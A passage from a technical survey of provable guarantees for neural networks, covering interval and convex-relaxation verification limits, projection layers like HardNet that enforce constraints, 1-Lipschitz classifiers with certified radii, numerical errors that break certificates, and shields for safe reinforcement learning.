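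The theorem is possible because different networks can compute the same function and have very different bounds. For example, take the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. One network computes it as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), and its interval bounds for x between 0 and 2 are [−1, 2]. Another computes it as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), and its bounds are [0, 1], which is the true range. In the second network, the inner ReLU keeps the output from exceeding 1 and the outer one keeps it from falling below 0, so it doesn't need terms to cancel.

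The general construction cuts the function's range into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network outputs 1 where the function is well above its slice and 0 where it is well below, and uses the same kind of clipping to keep its interval bounds between 0 and 1. On any box, slices well below the function's minimum contribute exactly their full height, and slices well above its maximum contribute nothing. Only slices near the minimum or maximum can introduce an error, and each introduces at most its own height. Baader, Mirman and Vechev illustrate this with 3x − x³ on inputs from −2 to 2, cut into five slices of height 0.8. For the box from −1 to 1, the true range is [−2, 2] and the network's bounds are [−2, 1.2], an error of 0.8 where 1.6 is allowed.

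The two theorems are compatible because only one of them allows an error. To prove the three points robust up to a radius of 0.999, one can approximate 1 − |x| with δ = 0.0005. The function is at least 0.001 on the middle region and at most −0.001 on the outer ones, so an error of 0.0005 cannot change any sign. The same method works for every radius below 1, with a smaller δ each time. But full robustness requires a single network to cover all of these radii, and the margin shrinks to zero as the radius approaches 1, while the network's error does not.

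### The size of these networks and the work of finding them

The construction lays a grid over the inputs, fine enough that the function changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring points, and builds each slice from bumps placed on that grid. This is impractical for building a classifier because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of boxes when a verifier splits every input. Baader, Mirman and Vechev left open how large such networks have to be and how hard it is for standard training to find them.

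Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to most activation functions in use and partly answer the question of difficulty. Their construction also grows exponentially with the size of the domain. They then study how hard it is to find the output range, to within δ, of a network whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. If δ is ½ or more, the task is trivial, because ½ is close enough to both ends of any possible range. For any smaller δ, they prove that the task is harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. If there were a fast way to convert any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, the task would be easy, since one interval pass through the converted network would give the range. So no conversion method can be fast in every case.

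This is a worst-case result about converting arbitrary networks. It does not show that a provable image classifier must be enormous, or that training cannot find one, since training may arrive at a function that suits interval analysis from the start.

### Tighter relaxations in one variable

Intervals are the loosest relaxation in common use, so a tighter one might avoid their limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions can be computed by some network for which a given relaxation is precise, meaning that its bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum on every box. The paper considers continuous piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight or flat pieces joined without gaps. Every function computed by a ReLU network has this form.

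The study includes two versions of CROWN, one whose lower line always has slope 0 and one whose lower line always has slope 1. It also includes the triangle relaxation, which uses both lower lines along with the upper one. These three lines enclose the smallest convex set that contains the bend of a ReLU, so no relaxation that treats each neuron separately can be tighter. Multi-neuron relaxations treat several neurons of a layer together and can represent how their outputs depend on one another. The results for functions of one variable are as follows.

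| Relaxation | All monotone functions | All convex functions | All piecewise-linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| CROWN, fixed lower slope | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tighter relaxation can also be exact for more of the networks that compute a given function. A convex function with n straight pieces has n − 1 bends, and a network can produce each bend with a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, while CROWN with slope 0 is exact for only one network of a comparable form. Baader, Müller and colleagues therefore hypothesise that training on tighter relaxations could produce better networks if someone solves the optimisation problems that Jovanović and colleagues found. Their results for functions of several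 variables are less encouraging.

### The maximum of two numbers

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on the function max(x, y). This function is convex and never decreases when either input grows, so its values at the lower-left and upper-right corners of a box give its exact range there.

The natural network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both range from 0 to 1, then x − y ranges from −1 to 1, and the triangle's upper line bounds ReLU(x − y) above by (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the network's true maximum output is 1.

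Changing the network cannot make the bounds exact on every box. A finite network has finitely many bends, so somewhere on the line x = y there is a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Baader, Müller and colleagues show that, within this neighbourhood, a one-ReLU network of the form just described computes the same function with bounds at least as tight. Since that network's bounds are not exact, neither are the original network's. Therefore, no single-neuron relaxation can be precise for all convex, monotone functions of several variables.

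A relaxation that treats the neuron together with all the inputs to its layer solves this case. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that this relaxation adds the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most 1 − y. The sum y + ReLU(x − y) therefore cannot exceed 1, so the bound is exact without any change to the network. The bound is also exact on smaller boxes inside the unit square, because the output is a linear function of quantities whose convex hull the relaxation computes exactly.

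### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Multi-neuron relaxations still fail on some networks. Mao and colleagues consider the tightest relaxation that works layer by layer, which computes the exact convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs. A small version of their construction has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x). As x increases, (a, b) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The convex hull of this bent path is a filled triangle, which includes the point (1, ½) even though the path never passes through it. The remaining layers compute |a − 1| + |b − ½|. This is 0 at (1, ½) but at least ½ on the path, so the relaxation returns a lower bound of 0 instead of ½. Multiplying the output by 1,000 raises the error to 500.

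Another network, with a single hidden layer, computes the same function as the one in this example, and multi-neuron bounds are exact for it. The table above covers only the best network for each function, but a verifier has to check the network it is given.

The barrier remains even when a relaxation considers several layers at once. Mao and colleagues prove that a relaxation still fails on some networks if it can treat any fixed fraction of the layers together, such as 90%. Their proof takes a network like the one above and inserts layers between its two halves that pass values on unchanged, until no group of layers treated together spans both halves. Only treating the entire network at once gives exact bounds in every case, and that amounts to solving the original problem. The result also holds for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Mao and colleagues formalised their proofs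 in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

One way around the barrier is to change the network. Mao and colleagues show that for any network and any one convex input set, an equivalent network exists whose multi-neuron bounds are exact. They construct it by adding a final stage that clips the output to its true minimum and maximum. This does not help with verification, because one must already know those two values to build the clip.

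They contrast this result with the failure of single-neuron relaxations on max(x, y), but the clipped network has exact bounds on one chosen input set, while the failure concerns exactness on every box. On the unit square alone, plain intervals are exact for the network ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y))), which also computes the maximum. The advantage of multi-neuron relaxations here is that they give exact bounds for the original network on every box.

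Splitting the input also restores exactness, as branch and bound already does with simpler relaxations. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any piece of the input set that remains convex as it passes through each layer, so splitting can often stop before the state of every ReLU is fixed. For a network that computes the maximum of d numbers by successive comparisons, Mao and colleagues find that branch and bound with a common single-neuron relaxation ends up with 2ᵈ⁻¹ pieces, or 524,288 for 20 numbers, while the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation needs one. However, computing this relaxation takes a lot of work on large networks, so using fewer pieces does not necessarily save time.

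### What the theorems explain about measured accuracy

Mirman and colleagues overstate their impossibility results when they present them as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem requires regions that grow until they touch, whereas an image benchmark fixes ε in advance. If no two differently labelled images have regions that touch or overlap, some continuous function classifies every region correctly by a positive margin. The universal approximation theorem for interval bounds then guarantees that some ReLU network classifies the entire dataset correctly and can be proved robust with intervals alone. No theorem in this line of work therefore sets an upper limit on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

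Such a network might store the labelled regions of the test images, which no training procedure sees. The theorem does not show that a network can learn from training images to be provably right about new ones, or that a network of the size researchers use can do so. The flat-topped network for the three points suggests why size might matter, since it needed steeper slopes and a particular arrangement of bends to be provable. A network with a limited number of neurons has fewer ways to compute a function without cancellation, so it can probably represent fewer functions provably than it can represent at all. How much this reduces accuracy on photographs is unknown.

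Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if training fails to find an accurate and provable network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed, but their theorem does not establish which. The limits of relaxations also matter less at the final check than during training, because the final check can use branch and bound, while training depends on the bounds themselves. According to Mao and colleagues, researchers have used multi-neuron relaxations to verify certified networks but not yet to train them.

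## Layers that cannot violate a constraint

The image classifiers described so far need a verifier because their architectures allow violations. Other architectures prevent violations whatever weights training produces. A projection layer moves any forbidden output into an allowed set, and a 1-Lipschitz network limits how much its output can change for a given change in its input.

### Moving an output into the allowed set

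*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) adds a projection layer to the end of an ordinary network. The layer enforces affine constraints, each of which limits a weighted sum of the outputs. The weights and limits may depend on the input, so a robot's permitted acceleration, for example, can depend on its distance from an obstacle.

Suppose a network has two outputs, y₁ and y₂, which must satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. A single constraint has the general form a·y ≤ b, where a lists the weights, and the layer returns

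y − a ReLU(a·y − b)/‖a‖².

The ReLU gives the amount by which the output exceeds the limit, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the network outputs (1, 1), the excess is 1 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the layer subtracts 0.5 from each output and returns (0.5, 0.5), the closest allowed point. An output of (0.2, 0.3) is within the limit, so the layer leaves it unchanged.

With several constraints, finding the closest allowed point usually means solving an optimisation problem for every input. HardNet-Aff, the version that Min and Azizan tested, uses a formula instead. The constraints take the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where each row of the matrix A holds the weights of one constraint, and l and u hold the lower and upper limits. A limit can be infinite if only one side matters, and two equal limits impose an equation. The layer returns

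y + A⁺[ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Multiplying the result by A shows why this works. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, the constrained quantities become Ay + ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u), which is Ay with every entry clipped to its limits.

The formula requires AAᵀ to have an inverse, so the rows of A must be linearly independent. A can therefore have at most as many rows as the network has outputs. Each row can have both a lower and an upper limit, so the layer can enforce up to twice as many inequalities as there are outputs. The allowed set must also contain at least one point. Because the rows are independent, it does as long as no lower limit exceeds its upper limit.

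HardNet-Aff does not always return the closest allowed point. Suppose the example also has the constraint y₁ ≤ 1, which the raw output (1, 1) already satisfies. The layer leaves y₁ at 1 and lowers y₂ to 0, so it returns (1, 0), although (0.5, 0.5) is closer and satisfies both constraints. In general, the layer does not change any constrained quantity that is already within its limits.

### Why little expressiveness is lost

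A network that always outputs (0, 0) satisfies y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 but is useless. The layer should also let the network approximate any function that obeys the constraint.

For a layer that outputs the closest allowed point, this follows from geometry. Let t be the output of the function we want to approximate, y the network's raw output and p the closest allowed point to y. If the allowed set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the triangle with corners y, p and t has an angle of at least 90 degrees at p. The side from y to t is therefore the longest, so p is at least as close to t as y is. If t is (0.4, 0.6) and the network outputs (1, 1), moving the output to (0.5, 0.5) reduces the error from 0.72 to 0.14.

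The argument fails if the set is not convex. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle at least one metre to its left or right, so its allowed positions are −1 or less and 1 or more. If the correct position is −1 and the network outputs 0.1, moving the output to the closest allowed position, 1, increases the error from 1.1 to 2.

HardNet-Aff can also increase the error, because it does not always choose the closest point. In the example with two constraints, it moves (1, 1) to (1, 0). If the correct output is (0, 1), the error rises from 1 to 1.41. Min and Azizan prove that the error grows by at most a factor of 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖, where the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. This bound is about 6.2 in the example. If A varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of inputs, the bound never exceeds some constant K. A network with an error of at most ε/K before the layer then has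 an error of at most ε after it. HardNet-Aff can therefore approximate any constraint-obeying function that the underlying networks can approximate.

K can be large when two constraints are nearly parallel. Suppose the limits are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≥ 0.5, and the network outputs (0, 0). The layer leaves y₁ at 0, so it has to raise y₂ to 50, although (0.5, 0) is also allowed. A motor command could therefore change far more than the limits require. The approximation theorem still holds, but the network before the layer has to be far more accurate, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

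### Hard constraints compared with penalties

Min and Azizan compared HardNet-Aff with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty for violations, and DC3, which corrects the output by taking gradient steps that reduce the violation. In their first experiment, the networks learned a function of one variable on the interval from −2 to 2, with limits that differed between parts of the interval. The 50 training points all lay between −1.2 and 1.2. HardNet-Aff had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the plain network, 2.36 with the penalty and 1.15 for DC3. It never violated the constraint, while each of the others had a maximum violation of at least 2.31.

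Most of the gain in accuracy came from regions without training data, where the constraint was the only information available. When the training points covered the whole interval, HardNet-Aff had an error of 0.06 and the others had errors of 0.04 or 0.05, though only HardNet-Aff never violated the constraint.

The other two experiments involved minimising a function of 100 variables under 50 equations and 50 inequalities, and steering a simulated wheeled robot around two obstacles. Lower objective values and control costs are better, provided that the constraints hold.

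| Task | Method | Objective or cost | Largest violation | Test time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 |
| | Plain network | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.32 |
| | Penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| | DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.61 |
| | HardNet-Aff | −14.10 | 0 | 6.69 |
| Robot | Conventional safe controller | 948.32 | 0 | 579.29 |
| | Plain network | 421.92 | 157.62 | 0.23 |
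| | Penalty | 480.10 | 6.92 | 0.22 |
| | DC3 | 480.21 | 6.86 | 15.71 |
| | HardNet-Aff | 518.85 | 0 | 2.71 |

On the optimisation task, HardNet-Aff came close to the solver's objective value in less than a hundredth of the time. The network with the penalty slightly violated all 50 equations, which could matter a great deal if the equations described a physical balance. HardNet-Aff took 1,344 seconds to train, compared with 78 seconds for the network with the penalty.

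On the robot task, HardNet-Aff's cost was about 8% higher than that of the penalty method, which broke the safety condition. The conventional controller also kept the robot safe, but its cost was much higher because at each moment it stays as close as possible to a controller that ignores the obstacles. HardNet-Aff was trained on whole journeys, so it could learn to start turning earlier.

### Constraining a forecast's uncertainty

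The same idea works for a network that predicts a probability distribution. In *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025) project the distribution so that every sample from it obeys the constraint.

Suppose a network predicts two quantities that must sum to 1, and its raw forecast treats them as independent normal variables, each with mean 1 and variance 1. Projecting every possible outcome to the closest point where the sum is 1 gives a normal distribution in which each quantity has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Their correlation is now −1, so whenever one is above its mean, the other is below its mean by the same amount. For linear equations like this one, the method computes the new mean and covariance directly, without drawing samples during training.

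For nonlinear constraints, the method replaces the projection with a linear approximation near the mean, so the distribution obeys the constraint only approximately. It can instead project each sample separately when forecasting, which takes more computation. Utkarsh and colleagues report mean squared errors up to 15 times lower than the baselines' on forecasting problems and differential equations, and improvements of up to 2.5 times on a score that rewards distributions for being both narrow and well matched to the outcomes.

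### When the layer blocks learning

A projection layer can block the gradient that the network needs for training. Suppose the constraint is again y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, the raw output is (1, 1) and the correct output is (0.2, 0.2). The layer returns (0.5, 0.5), which is too high. Lowering the raw output to (0.9, 0.9) would move it closer to the correct output, but the layer would still return (0.5, 0.5). The loss does not change, so its gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from this example.

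In general, the gradient vanishes when the change that would reduce the loss is a combination of the weight vectors of the violated constraints. This is always the case if there are as many constraints as outputs and the raw output violates them all. Min and Azizan produced the problem by training a small network on one example with a low learning rate. Adding another example or raising the learning rate tenfold solved it. They argue that the problem rarely matters in practice because training averages the gradient over many examples. As a precaution, one can begin training without the layer and use a penalty to bring the raw outputs into the allowed set. Min and Azizan did this for the first 100 passes through the data in the optimisation experiment.

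Adding the layer only after training would avoid the problem, but the network could not adapt to it. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CAffNet* with their own projection layer on a simulated robot, which got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. When they trained the network with the layer in place, the robot arrived near the goal.

### Too many constraints

HardNet-Aff's guarantee requires the rows of A to be independent. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1, y₂ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. With three rows and only two outputs, the rows are dependent and AAᵀ has no inverse. The general pseudoinverse A⁺, which exists for every matrix, moves (1, 1) to (⅔, ⅔). The sum is then 4/3, which violates the third constraint even though all three can be satisfied together.

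CAffNet avoids this by trying different combinations of constraints, each with no more constraints than there are outputs. For each combination, it computes a point where those constraints hold with equality, or as nearly as possible. It discards every point that violates any constraint and returns the remaining point closest to the raw output. Without a learned term that can slide the point along a boundary, it would reject (1, 1) in this example and choose (0.5, 0.5) over (1, 0) and (0, 1). Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one allowed point always remains if the constraints do not contradict one another.

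The number of combinations grows quickly. In one of their experiments, a network with five outputs had to satisfy three equations and five inequalities. Written as inequalities, these become 11 constraints, which have 1,023 combinations of five or fewer. CAffNet satisfied them all but took 1,298 milliseconds on the test problems, compared with 1.76 for HardNet-Aff. A version of CAffNet that tries fewer combinations took 714 milliseconds. HardNet-Aff violated nearly all the equations by small amounts, but this experiment has more constraints than the method's guarantee covers, so the result does not contradict Min and Azizan's proof.

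*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear constraints, which are harder still, by repeatedly approximating them with linear ones and adjusting the output at each step. Under certain regularity conditions, this brings the violation below any chosen tolerance, but only after enough steps, so the guarantee is weaker than HardNet-Aff's.

### One output at a time

The designer must be able to write down the constraint before training. This is easy for some physical laws. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) uses HardNet-Aff to enforce constraints such as conservation of traffic flow at a junction, which follow directly from the network's layout.

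Avoiding collisions is harder because it depends on many outputs in a row. In HardNet's robot experiment, Min and Azizan used a control barrier function, which converts the requirement to stay out of an obstacle into a limit on the robot's current command. A function of the distance to the obstacle alone does not work, because acceleration does not immediately affect how fast that distance changes. Min and Azizan therefore combined the distance with its rate of change.

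The layer enforces the resulting limit, but the proof that the limit prevents collisions is separate and relies on a model of the robot.

### Limiting how fast the output changes

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. A 1-Lipschitz network's output therefore never moves farther than its input.

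Designers can enforce this limit one layer at a time. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear layer's limit is its spectral norm, the greatest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. ReLU never stretches distances. If every layer has a limit of 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is.

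Multiplying the limits of an ordinary network's layers in the same way also gives a bound, but it is usually too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 2 give a bound of 1,024. The network's true maximum stretch may be far lower, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most.

A penalty during training can push the spectral norms towards 1, but it does not guarantee that they reach 1. A stricter method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ as the layer's weights. The result is always orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training can change only the angle. Another method starts with an orthogonal matrix and uses an optimiser that keeps it orthogonal at every step. With exact arithmetic, both methods keep the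 layer 1-Lipschitz throughout training.

### From a margin to a certified radius

For a classifier, this limit gives a proof of robustness from a single ordinary pass through the network. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest. An altered input can change the answer only if it reduces the difference between the winning score and some other score to zero.

If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most d. The difference between two scores changes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If each changes by s, the list moves by √(s² + s²) = √2 s, while the difference changes by 2s, which is √2 times as much. The difference can therefore shrink by at most √2 d, so the answer cannot change as long as d is below margin/√2, which is called the certified radius.

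If the scores are 1.3, 0.8 and 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.354. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is about 90/255. The image therefore has a certificate at the standard test radii of 36/255 and 72/255, but not at 108/255.

A large margin doesn't show that a classifier is robust unless there is a limit on how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes. Brau and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, yet the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

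Finding the radius takes almost no more computation than classifying the image, whereas branch and bound took seconds per image on De Palma's interval-trained networks. But the certified accuracies are not comparable, because the specifications differ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps of 1/255, or all of them to change by about two-thirds of a step. An ε of 2/255, used to test the interval-trained classifiers, allows all of them to change by two steps, which is a Euclidean distance of about 111/255, but no value can change by more than two.

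### Why ReLU is a poor fit

Limiting the norm of every layer can exclude more functions than the Lipschitz limit requires. The function |x| is 1-Lipschitz, since its slope is −1 or 1. The usual ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer's weights are 1 and −1 and the second layer's are 1 and 1, so each layer has a norm of √2. Scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 halves the output to |x|/2.

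No other arrangement of norm-limited linear layers and ReLUs computes |x| exactly. The slope of |x| is −1 or 1 everywhere except at 0, so every layer must pass on each change in the input at full size. A ReLU that is switched off blocks any part of the change that reaches it, and the norm limit keeps later layers from amplifying the rest to compensate. Every ReLU that receives part of the change must therefore stay on for all values of x, which makes the network linear and so unable to compute |x|.

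A layer that sorts its inputs avoids this loss. GroupSort, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, divides the neurons into small groups and sorts the values in each. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the size of a small change. For example, a network can compute |x| using two linear layers of norm 1 with a sort between them. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting puts the larger first, giving |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer multiplies these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds the results.

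Brau and colleagues report that Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function. But the proof is for distance measured as the largest change in any one value, and extending it to Euclidean distance is not straightforward.

ReLU can also work if the layer adds its input back in. The layer x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so it is 1-Lipschitz, although bounding its two terms separately would only show that it stretches distances by at most a factor of 3. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz networks which add inputs back in this way can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded set. It is still unknown whether this holds for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers need.

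These networks can also solve the three-point problem from the previous section, on which interval bounds fail. With a single score, the factor of √2 disappears, so the certified radius is the absolute value of the score. For the function 1 − |x|, this radius is 1 at all three points, which is full robustness. Interval bounds therefore fail on this problem because of their method of proof, even though a fully robust function exists.

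### What the limit costs in accuracy

1-Lipschitz functions can represent any boundary between classes that functions with larger Lipschitz constants can, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest. For example, dividing the scores of a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 100 by 100 gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier with the same answers. But its margins are also 100 times smaller, so its certified radii may be tiny. The loss of accuracy comes from demanding large radii, from architectures that cannot represent the necessary function and from training that fails to find it.

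Training therefore has to increase the margins. One common loss penalises the network on an image until the margin of the correct class reaches √2 ε, where ε is the desired radius. Aiming for larger radii usually lowers standard accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares networks on CIFAR-10. Among those trained without extra images, an older network called AOL has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 (49.0%), but its standard accuracy is only 71.6%. The larger of the two LipNeXt networks in the comparison reaches 43.3% certified accuracy and 85.0% standard accuracy.

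LipNeXt is a 1-Lipschitz architecture that Hu and colleagues scaled up to two billion parameters. Image classifiers usually combine neighbouring pixels with convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if one weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

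The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a strong 1-Lipschitz network from 2025. The CIFAR networks also trained on images from a generative model.

| Images | Network | Parameters (millions) | Standard (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | At 72/255 (%) | At 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| | BRONet | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
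| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| | BRONet | 68 | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| | BRONet | 75 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |

Some of the improvement comes from size. Trained without generated images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters has a standard accuracy of 81.5% on CIFAR-10, about the same as BRONet's 81.6%. Its certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255, so the architecture or its training seems to help too.

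On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues report a 3% gain over earlier work, but their baseline is a BRONet trained without generated images. A BRONet trained with them reaches 40.7% certified accuracy with only 86 million parameters. This LipNeXt was also trained without generated images, so it might improve with them. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet.

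More training data improves certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the set again.

The method is hard to apply to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the output's rate of change can increase without limit as the input grows. No single Lipschitz constant therefore holds for all inputs. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

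### Rounding and underestimated norms

Rounding can break both guarantees. A projection layer may return outputs whose sum is slightly above 1. A designer can allow for this by setting the limit slightly below 1, but cannot do the same for a constraint that requires the sum to exactly equal 1.

In a Lipschitz network, an error in a layer's spectral norm affects every certificate. Many implementations estimate this norm with the power method, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector and measures how much the vector grows. The estimate approaches the true norm from below. For example, a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged has norm 2, but starting from a vector with equal coordinates, the first estimate is 1.58. Certified radii computed from that estimate would be about 26% too large.

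Such errors have produced false certificates. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, a method for training Lipschitz classifiers. In one demonstration, the implementation certified a network as robust on 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance. Tobler and colleagues also built a certifier and proved it correct with Dafny, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs.

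LipNeXt avoids the power method but introduces other small errors. It trains in 16-bit arithmetic and often approximates the matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series, so its matrices drift from orthogonality until a correction at the end of each pass through the data. Before relying on the certificates, a user could compute an upper bound on the norm of each trained matrix and divide the radii by the product of these bounds. The remaining risk would be rounding error when the network computes its scores.

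## Shields that remove unsafe actions

A projection layer can keep a robot from hitting an obstacle only if someone has already worked out which commands are safe in each situation. For a system with finitely many states, a program can work this out automatically from a specification and a model of what each action may lead to. The program produces a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system runs.

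Most shields protect policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns to prefer those that bring more reward in the long run. An agent that learns to drive this way will probably crash during training. Penalising crashes makes them rarer but does not rule them out.

### Computing a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) treat safety as a game between the system and its environment. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state, and it must be able to win against every environment response the model allows, however unlikely.

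To find the states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, the program starts with all the safe states. It deletes each state from which no action is sure to keep the system in the set. Deleting states may leave others without such an action, so the program repeats this step until there are no more to delete. The shield then allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the remaining set.

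Suppose the water level in a tank must stay between 1 and 4. Each second, the level rises by 1 or 2 if the valve is open and falls by 1 if it is closed.

| Level | If open | If closed | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | Opening |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 | Both |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 | Closing |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 3 | Closing |

Every level has at least one sure action, so the program deletes nothing. The shield forbids closing the valve at level 1 and opening it at levels 3 and 4.

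If only levels 1 and 2 were safe, the program would delete level 1, because opening might raise the water to 3 and closing would lower it to 0. It would then delete level 2, because closing leads to the deleted level 1 and opening raises the water to at least 3. No safe levels would remain, so no shield could keep that tank safe.

A shield can prevent accidents several steps in advance because the program that builds it deletes unsafe states repeatedly. If a car is too close to a cliff to stop, the program deletes that state even though the car is still on the road. It then deletes any earlier state from which the car cannot avoid reaching a deleted one. The resulting shield makes the car brake while it still has room to stop.

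Alshiekh and colleagues use a larger tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve must keep each new setting for three seconds to limit wear, so the safe actions depend on recent valve settings as well as the water level. The game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an inflow of 2 litres per second for three seconds could raise the level from 94 litres to the forbidden 100.

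The tank also has a heater whose energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. The agent has to learn this relationship, but the shield's model can leave it out because it does not affect safety. A shield can therefore be much simpler than the policy it protects. In an experiment with the submarine game Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had rescued.

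Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the specification in any environment that fits the model, and that the shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, allowing it would create a risk of violation that no later action could remove.

### Before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. At level 3, a masking shield offers the agent only "close", while a correcting shield lets the agent choose "open" but closes the valve instead.

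With masking, the agent in effect learns in a world where the unsafe actions do not exist. Algorithms that are guaranteed to converge without a shield still converge with one, provided the agent can observe any extra information the shield keeps, such as how long ago the valve last moved. But the policy must handle a set of available actions that changes from state to state. Correction works with any policy, including one fully trained before the shield was built.

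When a correcting shield replaces an agent's action, training still has to assign a reward to the action the agent chose. One option is to punish the choice, so that the agent learns to avoid opening the valve at level 3 without ever flooding the tank. The other is to credit "open" with the reward that closing earned, but then the agent has no reason to prefer "close", and its final policy may well include unsafe choices. Neither option guarantees a safe policy, so the shield has to remain in place after training. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, a 2026 paper on shields computed from data, accordingly measures performance by the return, or total reward, of the agent and shield together.

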